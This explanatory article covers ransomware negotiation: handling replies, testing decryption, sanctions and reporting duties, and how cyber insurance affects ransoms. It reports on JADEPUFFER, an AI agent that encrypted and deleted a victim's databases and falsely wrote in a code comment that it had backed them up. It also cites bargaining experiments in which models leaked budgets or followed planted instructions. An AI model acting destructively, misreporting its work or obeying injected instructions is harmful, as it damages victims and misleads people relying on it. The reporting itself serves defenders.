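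The most a company will pay may be less than it can afford, and even a rich company may refuse to pay anything. The hackers needed a reply to learn more about this limit, and the company sent one. According to Israel National News, the company's representative said that a manager would not approve anything near the demand, that experts had advised that such an attack typically cost $60,000 to $80,000, and that the company was willing to negotiate.

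The first point is partly useful, because a representative who can't approve payments has a natural reason for delay. But objecting that the amount is too high concedes that a lower amount might be acceptable, which shifts the conversation from whether to pay to how much. It also reveals that a particular manager makes the decision, to hackers who had just stolen executives' personal details. Saying "I can't approve payments, and I will pass on your message" keeps the reason for delay without making that concession or identifying the manager.

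In the second point, the company named a figure and got nothing in return. An extortionist who reads "$60,000 to $80,000" has in effect received an offer of $80,000, so the lower number is wasted. If the two sides later met halfway between the company's figure and $500,000, starting from $80,000 would cost the company $10,000 more than starting from $60,000. Mentioning experts also suggests that the company is preparing to pay. The range was a low anchor with a reason attached, which helped, but the reason was what other attacks cost, and the hackers could answer that the other victims hadn't lost these files. A single lower figure, tied to what the hackers had proved they held, would have been harder to dismiss.

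The model's third point to the hackers, that the company seemed open to negotiation, needed no analysis because the company had just told them so. The company could have kept the talks open by asking a practical question, without volunteering that it was willing to negotiate.

A safer first reply might have read: "I have received your message. I can't approve payments. Before anyone here can consider this, we need a complete list of the files and the three samples named below. I will write again on Thursday at 15:00."

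This still shows that the company will talk, as any reply would. It also leaves $500,000 as the only figure under discussion for a few days, and a high anchor may grow stronger if nobody challenges it. A company that is still finding out what the hackers took has no basis for a counteroffer, but one that already knows, and has decided to make an offer, might do better to reply at once with a low figure.

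The model's next piece of advice was to present the payment as "insurance" against the damage from a leak, so that it wouldn't feel like a penalty. The comparison is weak because an insurer pays when harm occurs, whereas these sellers would cause the harm and pay for none of it. But a spokesperson gains little by arguing over the word, and would do better to ask exactly what would happen to the files after a payment and how the company could check, since it would have no way to do so.

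According to NEWSru.co.il, nobody has reported whether the hackers got any money, so it is impossible to tell whether the reply or the advice made a difference. One of Gambit's researchers recommended good backups, but backups wouldn't have removed the threat to publish.

### Should victims use a model too?

Cristal thinks AI is poorly suited to writing replies. In March 2025 Cristal told the technology site TechRepublic, in remarks that Jackson reports, that AI typically isn't sensitive enough to pick up on human emotion or provide the nuance needed to calm a situation down. Cristal added that it might lead a victim to use negative language or refuse outright. Cristal cites no test, and Sygnia sells negotiation by people. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and the argument about emotion is weaker when the other side may be a chatbot.

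Better reasons for caution come from the bargaining experiments described earlier, in which some models revealed their budgets, settled too readily or followed planted instructions. Giving a model the victim's payment limit and letting it send its own replies exposes the victim to all three risks.

Without a model, however, a small firm's negotiator is often an inexperienced owner typing late at night rather than someone like Cristal. A model could stop that owner from pleading, threatening or writing more than necessary. Refusing to let small firms use one would mainly help extortionists, who have no scruples about using models themselves.

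The Israeli case suggests that the most sensible use of a model is to check a reply before the victim sends it, by asking what an extortionist would learn from it. A capable model would very likely have caught the $60,000 to $80,000 range. A person should then decide what to send. The victim should leave out the ceiling, the insurance policy and the stolen files, which the check doesn't require. It should run the check on a machine outside the affected network, using a service whose terms keep the text confidential, and ask its lawyer first, because the exchange could later become evidence.

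### A procedure for the talks

The following order suits most cases, including those in which the victim never learns whether the counterpart is automated.

1. Choose one channel and one spokesperson before replying. Hardin describes criminals who phone employees, write to their relatives and email former staff, all to get the company's attention. Staff should forward such messages without answering them. Unit 42 also reports a group that makes false emergency calls about employees to send armed police to their location. In Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, members of the Silent Ransom Group discuss kidnapping executives, among boasts and fantasies that nobody has verified. Any threat of violence should go straight to the police, whatever stage the talks have reached.

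2. Give the decision to somebody else. That person sets the ceiling and the final offer in writing, and tells the spokesperson only the next figure to offer. A spokesperson who doesn't know the ceiling can't reveal it under pressure, and can truthfully say that someone else has to approve any payment.

3. Begin restoring systems and preparing the legal reports on the first day. The talks exist partly to buy time for this work, so the team should keep a list of what each extra day will achieve. When nothing is left on the list, there is no further reason to stall.

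4. Use the first reply to ask for proof, and volunteer no finances, whether to plead poverty or to mention insurance. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company, one financial services firm paid $25.6 million and one nonprofit paid $26.8 million after a corrupt negotiator disclosed their limits. They might have paid heavily anyway, but they had lost any chance to bargain below those limits.

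5. Make each offer a single figure with a reason, and make each increase smaller than the last. Ask for something in return every time. If the offers are to suggest a limit, the team should choose that limit beforehand and check that the sequence points to it.

6. Ask for extra time well before a deadline, and propose a specific date. The team should plan what it will do if the extortionist refuses, including what it will tell customers and staff if the files appear. A company that has already drafted that announcement is less likely to make a large concession in the final hour.

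7. Ask for whoever can approve a lower price if the counterpart keeps repeating the same figure or ignores a reason that deserves an answer.

8. Treat an agreed price as a proposal. The spokesperson should say from the start that any payment needs further approval, because the company's lawyer still has to establish whether it may legally pay this group, and its technical team whether the payment would achieve anything.

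## Checking whether a payment would be lawful and would work

A company can start the legal and technical checks on the first day, because neither depends on the price and either can make further talks pointless. If an insurer is going to cover the ransom, it will usually have to consent to the payment too.

### Keys that don't exist

The attacker that Sysdig named JADEPUFFER probably could not have restored its victim's data in return for payment. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, describes an AI agent that broke into one server, moved on to a production database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. The agent generated a random key and printed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere. It then deleted the original records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up that data to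 another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Clark concludes that paying could not have recovered the records. However, the key may have survived in a log of the agent's session, because the agent corrected its own errors within seconds and so evidently read what its other commands printed. Even the key would not have restored the deleted databases.

The money might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a sample address, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the address from its training data or the attacker controls the wallet.

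Other accounts of the attack rely on the one by Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks. But the finding about the key comes from code that Sysdig published, so it holds whether a model or a person ran the attack. The claim of full autonomy is weaker because, according to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, Sysdig has confirmed that a person chose the victim and set up the attacker's servers.

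The attacker corrected the fault within weeks. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports a second attack through the same server, with the same contact address and a new program. The new program encrypts the files with a key, then locks that key with the attacker's public key. Only the matching private key can unlock it, and the attacker can keep that elsewhere. Most ransomware works this way, so a payment could in principle have worked the second time. Anyone still relying on the first report at the end of July would have wrongly concluded that it could not.

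Ordinary ransomware can have equally serious faults. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes a version written for ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. The program mistakenly overwrites four bytes of its public key with zeros before using it, so nobody, including the criminals, has a matching private key. Computer Weekly reports that another program, Sicarii, creates a new pair of keys each time it runs and discards the private one.

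ZeroFox expects more failures like these from inexperienced criminals who let agents run their attacks. It thinks established groups will wait for reliable tools, because their income depends on victims believing that paying will get them a working key. This is a forecast, but the precaution it suggests takes little effort. If the group is unknown or the malware is new, a specialist should examine it before anyone starts bargaining over the key.

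### What a test decryption proves

A test decryption like the one Akira offered would immediately expose the faults in Nitrogen and Sicarii, but it could easily miss the fault in VECT, a ransomware service that appeared in December 2025.

Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) explains that the VECT ransomware encrypts a file of up to 128 KB in a single pass, which the criminals can reverse. It encrypts four separate pieces of a larger file, each with its own random number, called a nonce. Decrypting a piece requires both the key and that piece's nonce, but VECT saves only the last of the four nonces. A victim who sent three short documents to test decryption would get them back intact, pay, and then find that the databases were still unusable.

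A recovery specialist might be able to rescue some data from the larger files without the criminals' help, although Check Point calls these files permanently destroyed. According to its technical details, the three lost pieces of each file add up to only 96 KB, and VECT leaves everything outside the four pieces unencrypted. A 130 KB document would lose most of its contents, but a 50 GB database would keep nearly all of its data. Losing the start of the file would make recovery harder.

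The victim should therefore choose the test files itself and include large ones from every kind of system the attackers encrypted. None should contain anything the extortionist could use. The technical team should compare the decrypted files with any older copies it has, because a file that opens may still be damaged. If the extortionist won't accept large files, the team needs to analyze the malware to find out whether it handles them differently.

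Even a good test shows only that the group can decrypt those files that day. Coalition's *What Happens When Threat Actors Go Rogue?* describes a case that the cyber insurer's response team handled. A group called Frag, then unfamiliar to the team, agreed to sell its decryption tool for $185,000. The team paid after the group showed the tool worked. Frag then said its developers had raised the price to $300,000.

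Coalition refused to send more unless Frag decrypted more files, and Frag couldn't. The team suspected that Frag had accidentally deleted its own tool, so they stopped negotiating and helped the company restore its data. The first test hadn't prevented the loss of the $185,000, but asking for a second one saved the victim from paying at least another $115,000.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

A company can test a decryption key, but it can't verify that criminals have deleted every copy of its files. A video of someone deleting a folder shows, at best, that one copy is gone. The affiliate, the core group and anyone who bought or stole the data from them may have others. Veeam, the software company that owns Coveware, said in an earlier report that no payment had ever led to deletion that a victim could verify.

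LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, and newer cases have gone wrong in other ways. After a breach in December 2024, an education software company paid to prevent a leak and received supposed proof of deletion. Coalition says the same criminal tried to extort an affected school district by letter months later. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Coveware reports that someone purportedly paid for its deletion, but a second criminal group had customers' names and samples of the data. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), reports suggested that someone had hacked Icarus itself, in which case the data could have spread even if Icarus kept its promise.

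A promise of deletion can still have some value. Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk of publication in the short or medium term. Suppose publication would cost a company $600,000 on top of the legal and notification costs it faces anyway, and paying would cut the chance of publication from 50% to 30%. The promise is then worth 20% of $600,000, or $120,000. Nobody can estimate those percentages well, but writing them down stops the company from paying as though payment removed the whole risk.

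The company also needs to know what the group took. Coalition describes a law firm whose extortionist wrote frantic messages of a sentence or two, then sent several polished paragraphs about a duty to report the attack to the SEC. The duty applied to public companies, but the firm was private. Coalition concluded that an inexperienced criminal, probably working alone, had pasted in an AI's answer without checking it. It later found that the criminal hadn't reached any particularly sensitive data. The firm refused to pay and restored its files from backups. A current model would be less likely to misapply the reporting rule, so a correct legal citation isn't evidence that the theft was serious.

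### Working out whether to pay

Suppose a company would spend $900,000 on recovery without a working key and $500,000 with one, and the ransom is $250,000. If the key has an 80% chance of working, the average cost of paying is:

$250,000 + (0.8 × $500,000) + (0.2 × $900,000) = $830,000

That is $70,000 less than refusing. If the key has only a 50% chance of working, paying costs $950,000 on average, which is $50,000 more than refusing. A working key saves $400,000, so the company should pay at most $400,000 multiplied by the chance that the key works.

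| Chance that the key works | Average cost of paying $250,000 | Most the key is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $750,000 | $400,000 |
| 80% | $830,000 | $320,000 |
| 62.5% | $900,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $950,000 | $200,000 |

A common mistake is to compare the ransom with the whole cost of the attack. Veeam describes two casino companies that criminals attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. The $85 million difference doesn't measure what paying saved, because it leaves out what the first company spent on recovery after paying, and the two companies' losses might have differed anyway.

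Paying can also become more expensive than refusing if the key works badly. Halcyon (2026), a security firm, says that victims who pay recover 65% of their data on average. If the company in the example had to rebuild some systems despite having a working key, recovery might cost $600,000 instead of $500,000. Paying would then cost $910,000 on average, more than refusing, even with an 80% chance of getting a working key.

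Surveys give only a rough idea of whether 80% is realistic. Halcyon says that decryption tools fail or corrupt files in one case in five, which matches the 80% figure. In a survey by the security firm Semperis, 15% of victims who paid got no key or a corrupted one. TechRadar's *80% of firms that experienced a ransomware attack have paid up* reports a lower figure from the insurer Hiscox, with only 60% getting back all or part of their data. These surveys count different things, and none covers the group in the chat. The estimate should be higher if a test on large files succeeds, and lower if the group is unfamiliar and uses new malware.

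The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. At 80%, paying costs $750,000 in total if the key works and $1,150,000 if it doesn't, while refusing costs $900,000. A company that could survive a $900,000 loss but not a $1,150,000 one might sensibly refuse, even though paying is cheaper on average.

Payment can also lead to further demands. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 37% of the organisations that paid received a second demand. CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025) found that 83% of those that paid were later attacked again. That figure alone doesn't show that paying caused the later attacks, because a company that doesn't fix the original weakness is an easy target whether it paid or not. But a company that pays should budget for a second demand and another attack, as well as for legal fees and any penalty for an unlawful payment.

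The largest omission is the harm to other people. At 80%, the payment saves the company $70,000 on average and gives the criminals $250,000, some of which will help fund later attacks. If those attacks cost their victims more than $70,000, the payment does more harm than good overall.

### Finding out who would get the money

Sanctions forbid payments to people and organisations on a government's list. A company that wants to pay therefore has to find out who is behind a chat page, an invented name and a Bitcoin address. Its lawyer usually hires a specialist firm to compare the address, the malware, the contact details and the attacker's servers with the lists and earlier cases. Bitcoin's public ledger can show whether the wallet has exchanged money with a known group.

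The group's name alone isn't enough to identify who is making the demand, because affiliates work for several groups and anyone can use a well-known group's name. Executives, including some of Coalition's customers, received letters by post demanding $250,000 to $500,000 in the name of a ransomware group called BianLian. Unlike BianLian's known notes, the letters were in near-perfect English with complex sentences, and the Bitcoin wallets were new, with no links to active groups. Researchers quickly concluded that the letters were a hoax, and none of the recipients reported an attack.

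The prose was a useful clue there because BianLian had a recognisable style. A model can now rewrite any note, so screeners can no longer rely much on style to spot an impostor, or a sanctioned group using a new name. Wallets, contact addresses and code are harder to disguise with a model. JADEPUFFER's email address was in no threat database when Sysdig first searched for it, but within weeks it linked two attacks that used very different software.

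Finding no match in a sanctions search doesn't mean a payment is lawful, because in the United States the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise a company that paid a sanctioned group without knowing it. OFAC describes its main guidance on ransomware, from September 2021, as explanatory and without the force of law. The binding rules are in the sanctions themselves. American law doesn't forbid ransom payments in general, though the government strongly discourages them.

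A company can improve its position with OFAC before it pays. According to Business Insurance's *Treasury issues updated guidance on ransomware payments*, OFAC considers whether a victim reported the attack to the authorities and voluntarily disclosed an apparent violation. The law firm Freshfields says OFAC also considers the company's sanctions checks and cybersecurity. The company should therefore call the police early and keep a dated record of its sanctions searches and their results.

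The lists change, so the company should repeat the search on the day of payment. In July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned FirstVPN, a service that ransomware groups used to hide their connections, along with its administrator and a man who sold software for disguising malware. TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions FirstVPN and Ransomware Enablers Behind Attacks on Americans* traced a $120 payment to FirstVPN from the Qilin group. Sanctions on a supplier don't automatically cover its customers, but such a link is a reason to investigate further. In Britain, the *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024) warns of a change that could make an old screening system unreliable. The UK Sanctions List has been the only official source since 28 January 2026, after the Treasury office responsible for financial sanctions closed its separate list.

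### Duties to report a payment

A lawful payment may still require a report. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires organisations in 16 sectors to tell CISA, the federal cyber security agency, about a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) said the government was aiming to publish the rule in September 2026 but had set no firm date. A company in one of those sectors should check whether the rule has taken effect.

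Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and many operators of critical infrastructure, to report a ransom payment to the government within 72 hours of making it. They must also report payments that someone else, such as an insurer or a response negotiator, makes on their behalf. The reporting law doesn't forbid the payment itself. The report must describe the communications with the extortionist, so the company needs to save the whole chat before the group closes the page.

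In July 2025 the British government said it would go further and ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including hospitals, councils and schools. Other organisations would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned group. Victims would also have to report attacks within 72 hours. These plans need legislation, so a British victim's lawyer has to check which parts are in force at the time of the attack.

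### Should governments ban payments?

The main argument for a ban is that paying can save each victim money, but the payments together make extortion profitable. The company in the example saves $70,000 and passes a larger cost on to strangers. If criminals knew that no hospital could pay, they would have less reason to attack hospitals. A ban would also strengthen the victim's negotiator, who could truthfully say that no deadline or discount would make payment possible.

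The main objection to a ban on payments is that it would do the most harm to the victims with the most to lose. A company with good backups would hardly be affected, but one that couldn't rebuild its records might close. A hospital might have to cancel operations for weeks while a working decryption key was for sale. Some victims would pay secretly, which would leave them open to further blackmail. A ban that covers only public bodies might also lead criminals to target private companies instead.

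Automation somewhat weakens the case for banning ransom payments, because a ban that prevents most payments might not stop the attacks. Suppose the ransom is $20,000 and a ban cuts the share of victims who pay from 20% to 2%. The average income per victim would fall from $4,000 to $400. At the earlier illustrative cost of $2,000 per victim for a human negotiator, a group would lose money and probably stop. A group using a chatbot at $50 per victim would still make $350, before the cost of breaking in.

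The argument for mandatory reporting is easier to accept. Reporting places little burden on the victim, doesn't remove its last means of recovery, and gives police a wallet address while they may still be able to trace the money. Governments would also learn how often small firms pay, which they can't learn from response firms' figures. If victims also reported whether the decryption key worked, later victims could estimate their own chances from better evidence than a vendor's survey.

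## What insurers should change

Cyber insurance can pay for lost business, legal advice and data recovery, and often the ransom too. The insurer influences how much money is available and who negotiates, even though it never appears in the ransom chat. Extortionists also look through the stolen files for the policy it issued.

### How extortion cover works

A policy's overall limit is the most the insurer will pay. Extortion often has a lower limit, called a sublimit. The insured company bears the first part of any loss (the retention) and sometimes a percentage of the rest (co-insurance). Suppose a policy has a $1 million sublimit for extortion, a $50,000 retention and 20% co-insurance. If the company paid a $450,000 ransom, it would bear the first $50,000 and 20% of the remaining $400,000, or $130,000 in total. The insurer would pay the other $320,000.

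The insurer normally has to consent before the company pays a ransom, and a company that pays without consent may have to bear the whole amount. Many insurers keep an approved panel of lawyers and response firms, and may not cover anyone else's fees. The company is then the negotiator's client, but the insurer pays the negotiator's fees and may have chosen the negotiator. In practice, the company can stop a ransom payment, and so can the insurer unless the company has enough money to pay without it.

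Insurance can raise or lower the most a company would pay, depending on what else the policy covers. Take the manufacturer from the earlier example, to which a working key is worth $300,000, and ignore limits and retentions. If its policy covered the whole ransom but no lost production, it would agree to almost any price. If the policy covered lost production but no ransom, it would have no financial reason to pay at all. In general, a company that bears a share *r* of the ransom and a share *l* of the loss gains from paying only if the ransom is below:

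(*l* / *r*) × value of the key

The insurer bears the rest of both, so it gains only if the ransom is below:

((1 − *l*) / (1 − *r*)) × value of the key

| Company's share of the ransom | Company's share of the loss | Most the company would accept | Most the insurer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% | 50% | $1,500,000 | $167,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $60,000 | $540,000 |

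Whatever the shares, at least one of the two figures is no higher than $300,000. So if the insurer and the customer both have to agree to a payment, insurance can't push the ransom above what the key is worth. The consent clause is a useful restraint only if the insurer is willing to annoy a customer by refusing.

### Does insurance raise ransoms?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from a response firm. Of the insured victims, 44% paid, compared with 24% of the uninsured. Among those who paid, the average payment was €708,105 for insured victims and €133,016 for uninsured victims.

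Insured companies may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for revenue, backups, data theft, the year and the source of the case. Their hurdle model of 382 attacks estimated separately whether victims paid and how much they paid if they did. After the adjustments, insurance had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but insured victims who did pay gave about 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 5 times, and only 33 insured victims had paid.

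The adjustment may also hide part of insurance's effect on the decision to pay. Victims known only to the response firm paid in 52% of cases, and those known only to the police paid in 21%. The model attributes this difference to the response firm, but insurance is one reason companies hire such firms. If a policy brings in a firm that makes payment easier, adjusting for the firm also removes some of the policy's effect. However, companies also call for help when an attack is severe, so they may pay because of the severity rather than the firm.

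*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, a later paper by Meurs and colleagues, draws on the same collection of 481 incidents, so its results are not independent confirmation. Insurance again did not predict whether victims paid. It was associated with discounts about 22% smaller, but this was the only significant result (p = 0.039) among four tests of insurance and could easily be chance.

Smaller discounts can explain only a small part of the 2.8-fold difference in payments. If an uninsured company got $200,000 off a $400,000 demand, a 22% smaller discount would raise its payment from $200,000 to $244,000. Most of the difference must come from higher opening demands or from the kind of company that buys insurance. Companies that depend heavily on their computers are more likely to buy it, and they lose more when the computers stop.

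Another explanation is moral hazard, which means taking less care over a cost because someone else will bear it. It should also make insured victims pay more often, but they don't. Meurs and colleagues suggest this is because many policies also cover lost revenue, so a company can afford to hold out as well as to pay.

The explanation that matters most for AI is that criminals find the victim's insurance policy and demand more. *Ransomware Economics* found that insured victims paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, but it recorded only whether each victim had insurance, not whether the criminals knew about it. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports that attackers look for a policy soon after breaking in, and presents the 2.8 figure as the increase in demands when they find one. A company shouldn't expect to cut its ransom by nearly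 two thirds by hiding its policy.

British research is similarly cautious. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, by MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, was written for RUSI, a defence and security think tank. According to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, they found no compelling evidence that insurance was fuelling ransomware, but thought insurers did too little to make payment a last resort. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, by Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), found that people disagreed about whether insured victims were more likely to pay. In their model, either view can be right, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals took sensitive data.

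Insured companies probably pay larger ransoms, but nobody has shown how much of the difference insurance causes. This evidence justifies cheap precautions, but not a ban on covering ransoms. Meurs and colleagues point out that a ban might achieve little if payouts for other losses left the company with enough cash to pay the ransom.

### Why kidnap insurance is only a partial model

Insurers have had some success in keeping down ransoms for kidnapped people. They usually require policyholders to keep the policy secret, and they reimburse a ransom afterwards instead of supplying the cash. Specialist consultants try to settle near the usual local price, because one large payment encourages kidnappers to ask for more next time.

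This restraint depends on insurers caring about future ransoms. In the example of the company deciding whether to pay $250,000, paying saved it an average of $70,000. Suppose the payment also led to $400,000 of losses at other companies. An insurer that covered 5% of those losses would bear $20,000 and still prefer to pay. If insurers that together covered half of the losses followed a common rule, they would bear $200,000 and refuse to pay. A small group of insurers can keep to such a rule more easily than a large, competitive market can, but competition law may limit what they can agree to.

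The sellers differ as well. A kidnapper has to hide, guard and feed the hostage, which makes waiting expensive, while an extortionist with a chatbot can wait at almost no cost. Ransomware groups also change their names, and affiliates move between them, so an insurer can't easily reward a group that behaves predictably or punish one that doesn't. But the market is not completely anonymous, since four groups account for two thirds of the 237 transcripts that Meurs and colleagues collected.

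Kidnap insurance is a closer match when the criminals are selling a decryption key. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three got no key, eight got one that failed at first or only partly worked, and at least nine faced further demands. In one of those nine cases, the attacker accepted €10,000, then said the price was per server and asked for about €1.3 million more. Most attackers who sold keys still kept their word, as most kidnappers must for families to keep paying.

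Insurers can reasonably adopt secrecy and price discipline when they cover ransoms for decryption keys. They have much less reason to cover payments for a promise to delete stolen data, because criminals can keep a copy after the victim pays. Insurers could spend the same money on notifying customers and defending lawsuits.

### The negotiator who sold his clients' limits

Kidnap insurers' secrecy rule also assumes that the people who know about the policy are loyal. Angelo Martino, the response negotiator who secretly worked with the BlackCat group, was not. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts that Martino agreed with prosecutors, gives the ransoms that five of his clients paid:

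| Client | Date of attack | Ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | April 2023 | $26,793,000 |
| Hospitality company | September 2023 | $16,484,000 |
| Financial services company | October 2023 | $25,660,000 |
| Retailer | October 2023 | $6,100,000 |
| Medical company | October 2023 | $213,000 |

The total is about $75.25 million. Nobody knows how much of it the clients would have paid to a group without an informant.

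BlackCat's website had one chat that the victim could read and another that only Martino and the criminals could open. In the hospitality company's case, Martino used the hidden chat to tell the affiliate to search the stolen data for the insurance policy, and suggested naming the insurer in the next message. In the visible chat, he offered $1 million on the company's behalf and wrote that $17 million would put it out of business. The affiliate replied, "we know how much you can pay", and told the company to contact its insurer. If $17 million was the demand, as Martino's message suggests, the company got a discount of about 3%.

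A language model could have done the search that Martino recommended, and could look for an insurance policy in every set of stolen files, whereas BlackCat needed an informant. But Martino also passed on information that no policy contains. He reported that the insurer was approving only small amounts while the client wanted to offer more, and that the client badly needed the decryption tool, so the affiliate should threaten to delete it. A model could get this information only if the intruders could still read the company's messages during the talks. Keeping the policy out of the company's files therefore protects against a model much better than it protects against a corrupt negotiator.

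In July 2026 a judge sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The authorities had seized $10 million of his assets. Martino had also carried out BlackCat attacks with two other security professionals, a colleague and an employee of a different response firm, who each got 48 months.

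### Keeping the limit secret

Insurers and brokers should stop emailing complete policies, because each email leaves a copy in a mailbox that an intruder may search. They could put the extortion sublimit in a separate schedule, which the insured company's lawyer would keep on paper or in an account outside the company's network. The company needs an offline copy anyway, since it can't consult a policy on an encrypted server. Old quotes and renewal forms need the same care, because they show earlier limits, which are a good guide to the current one.

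This costs little, but it has a weakness. If insurers move policies to their own websites, one break-in there could expose thousands of limits.

Insurers could make a policy document less useful to extortionists by giving companies of similar size the same modest extortion sublimit. If every such company had $250,000 of cover, an extortionist who found one policy would learn almost nothing new. A company with more at stake would have to pay anything above that itself, which would give it a reason to bargain.

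An insurer could approve one offer at a time, because a hired negotiator, like the company's own spokesperson, needs to know only the next one. Martino typically received each client's insurance details and negotiating strategy as part of the job. Withholding them would have slowed him down but not stopped him, since he told the affiliate to keep refusing while he waited to learn the maximum. The company and insurer should therefore agree at the start on the final figure and the size of each increase, and not approve more just because the extortionist has refused an offer.

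### Choosing and paying negotiators

A background check probably wouldn't have caught Martino. His former employer, DigitalMint, says it ran such checks and had controls in line with industry standards, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. Martino had worked in security since at least 2015, including at a company that traces cryptocurrency.

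A second person in the chat might have helped more. Martino warned the criminals that he was working with a team member and would sign in to the hidden chat when he could. But the second person shouldn't come from the same firm, since one of Martino's accomplices was a colleague. An insurer could have its own claims specialist read the talks as they happen, on a separate login. An insurer can also employ the responders itself, as Coalition does with the team that handled the Frag case. That gives the insurer closer control, but the insured company then needs its own lawyer to object if their interests differ.

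Fees should not depend on the ransom, and a percentage of the discount isn't much better than a percentage of the payment. In the earlier anchoring example, the manufacturer paid $280,000 after a $1,000,000 demand, or $230,000 after a $400,000 demand. At 10% of the discount, the negotiator would earn $72,000 in the first case and $17,000 in the second, although the client paid less in the second. A fixed fee, with an agreed daily rate if the talks run long, avoids this. It won't deter a corrupt negotiator, because no honest fee can match the millions of dollars that Martino received from his crimes.

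Insurers are well placed to check for corruption because they see many cases from each firm on their panels. The visible chats in Martino's cases went to DigitalMint and the victims, and each could have passed for an honest negotiation that went badly. Comparing the cases might have made them look more suspicious. Suppose 30% of honest negotiations end with a payment within 10% of the opening demand. The chance that five in a row do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But an insurer that reviewed 400 honest negotiators with five cases each would expect about one such run by chance, so it should audit a negotiator with this record rather than accuse them.

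Insurers also can't be sure that negotiators are worth their fees. In the Dutch incidents, victims who used a response firm were more likely to get a discount, but their discounts were no larger than other victims'. An insurer that pays for negotiation should ask the firms on its panel for evidence that they lower the ransom.

### Paying for recovery before the ransom

Meurs and colleagues propose that insurers offer higher limits for business interruption than for extortion, or make the insured company pay a larger share of any ransom. Some policies already contain such terms, but the Dutch studies did not test whether they reduce ransom payments.

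The last row of the earlier table shows how this could work. A company that bears half the ransom but only a tenth of its other losses would refuse to pay more than $60,000 for a key worth $300,000. Its negotiator could truthfully say that paying more would make no financial sense.

The insurer has a reason to waive the co-insurance. At a ransom of $100,000, the company would refuse to pay because its half of the ransom is $50,000, while its share of the loss from refusing is $30,000. The insurer would then lose $270,000, so it would do better to pay the whole ransom itself. If extortionists learned that insurers did this, co-insurance would no longer restrain the price. The contract should therefore rule out a waiver, except perhaps where lives are at risk.

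Refusing also costs more in that case than paying would have, and customers would eventually pay the difference through their premiums. An insurer acting alone might lose business. The change makes most sense if several large insurers adopt it, or if it comes with help that makes refusal cheaper.

Of the ways insurers can help, supporting working backups has the strongest evidence. In *Ransomware Economics*, only 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid. Among victims with no backups, 27% paid, compared with 58% of those whose backups couldn't be restored, perhaps because companies with valuable data are more likely to keep backups. An insurer that only asks whether a customer has backups treats recoverable and unrecoverable ones the same. It should ask for the result of a recent test of restoring a whole system, and could contribute to the cost of the test.

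Such tests might find many failures. Computer Weekly quotes Meurs as saying that only about five organisations in 100 could recover from backups and that the rest paid. But in the published data, 31% of the victims whose backup status was known could recover fully, and most victims didn't pay.

For data extortion, where backups don't help, the equivalent is to pay for a quick investigation of what the criminals took, then for notification and legal defence. Some companies might want no ransom cover. In a British government survey cited by KirCCS, 57% of businesses had a rule or policy against paying ransoms. An insurer could offer such companies more recovery cover for the same premium.

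### Sharing claims records

Insurers could also help establish whether automation changes ransoms. The averages that response firms publish can't show this. Meurs and colleagues recommend that victims, insurers, response firms and police share more data, partly so that victims can tell whether a discount is genuine.

A useful record would include the opening demand, every offer, the outcome, and whether the extortionist had or mentioned the insurance policy. Researchers could use that last item to compare insured companies whose policies were found by criminals with similar companies whose policies weren't. A negotiator who suspects that the extortionist is using automation should record the evidence, such as reply times and sudden changes of style, as well as an opinion. A simple "yes" wouldn't distinguish chatbots from people who paste in a model's drafts.

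No single firm is likely to have enough cases to tell whether victims pay more often when a chatbot negotiates. Suppose 25% of victims pay when the counterpart is a person and 35% pay when it is a chatbot. Researchers would need about 330 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Mistakes in recording which kind of counterpart was involved would raise that number.

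A shared collection of negotiation records would be dangerous if it leaked, because criminals could use it to learn how negotiators bargain or to train a model. The Dutch researchers gave only one team member full access to the police and response-firm reports and published combined results. Insurers could give their records to a similarly restricted group. Outsiders would find it harder to spot errors, but this would be safer than circulating transcripts among competitors.

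### Wording for attacks that use AI

Policies should define extortion by the threat and the demand, so that cover applies whether a person or a model carried out the attack, wrote the demand or conducted the negotiation. Victims can rarely prove which it was, and an exclusion for "autonomous" attacks would start a dispute with the insurer in the middle of a crisis.

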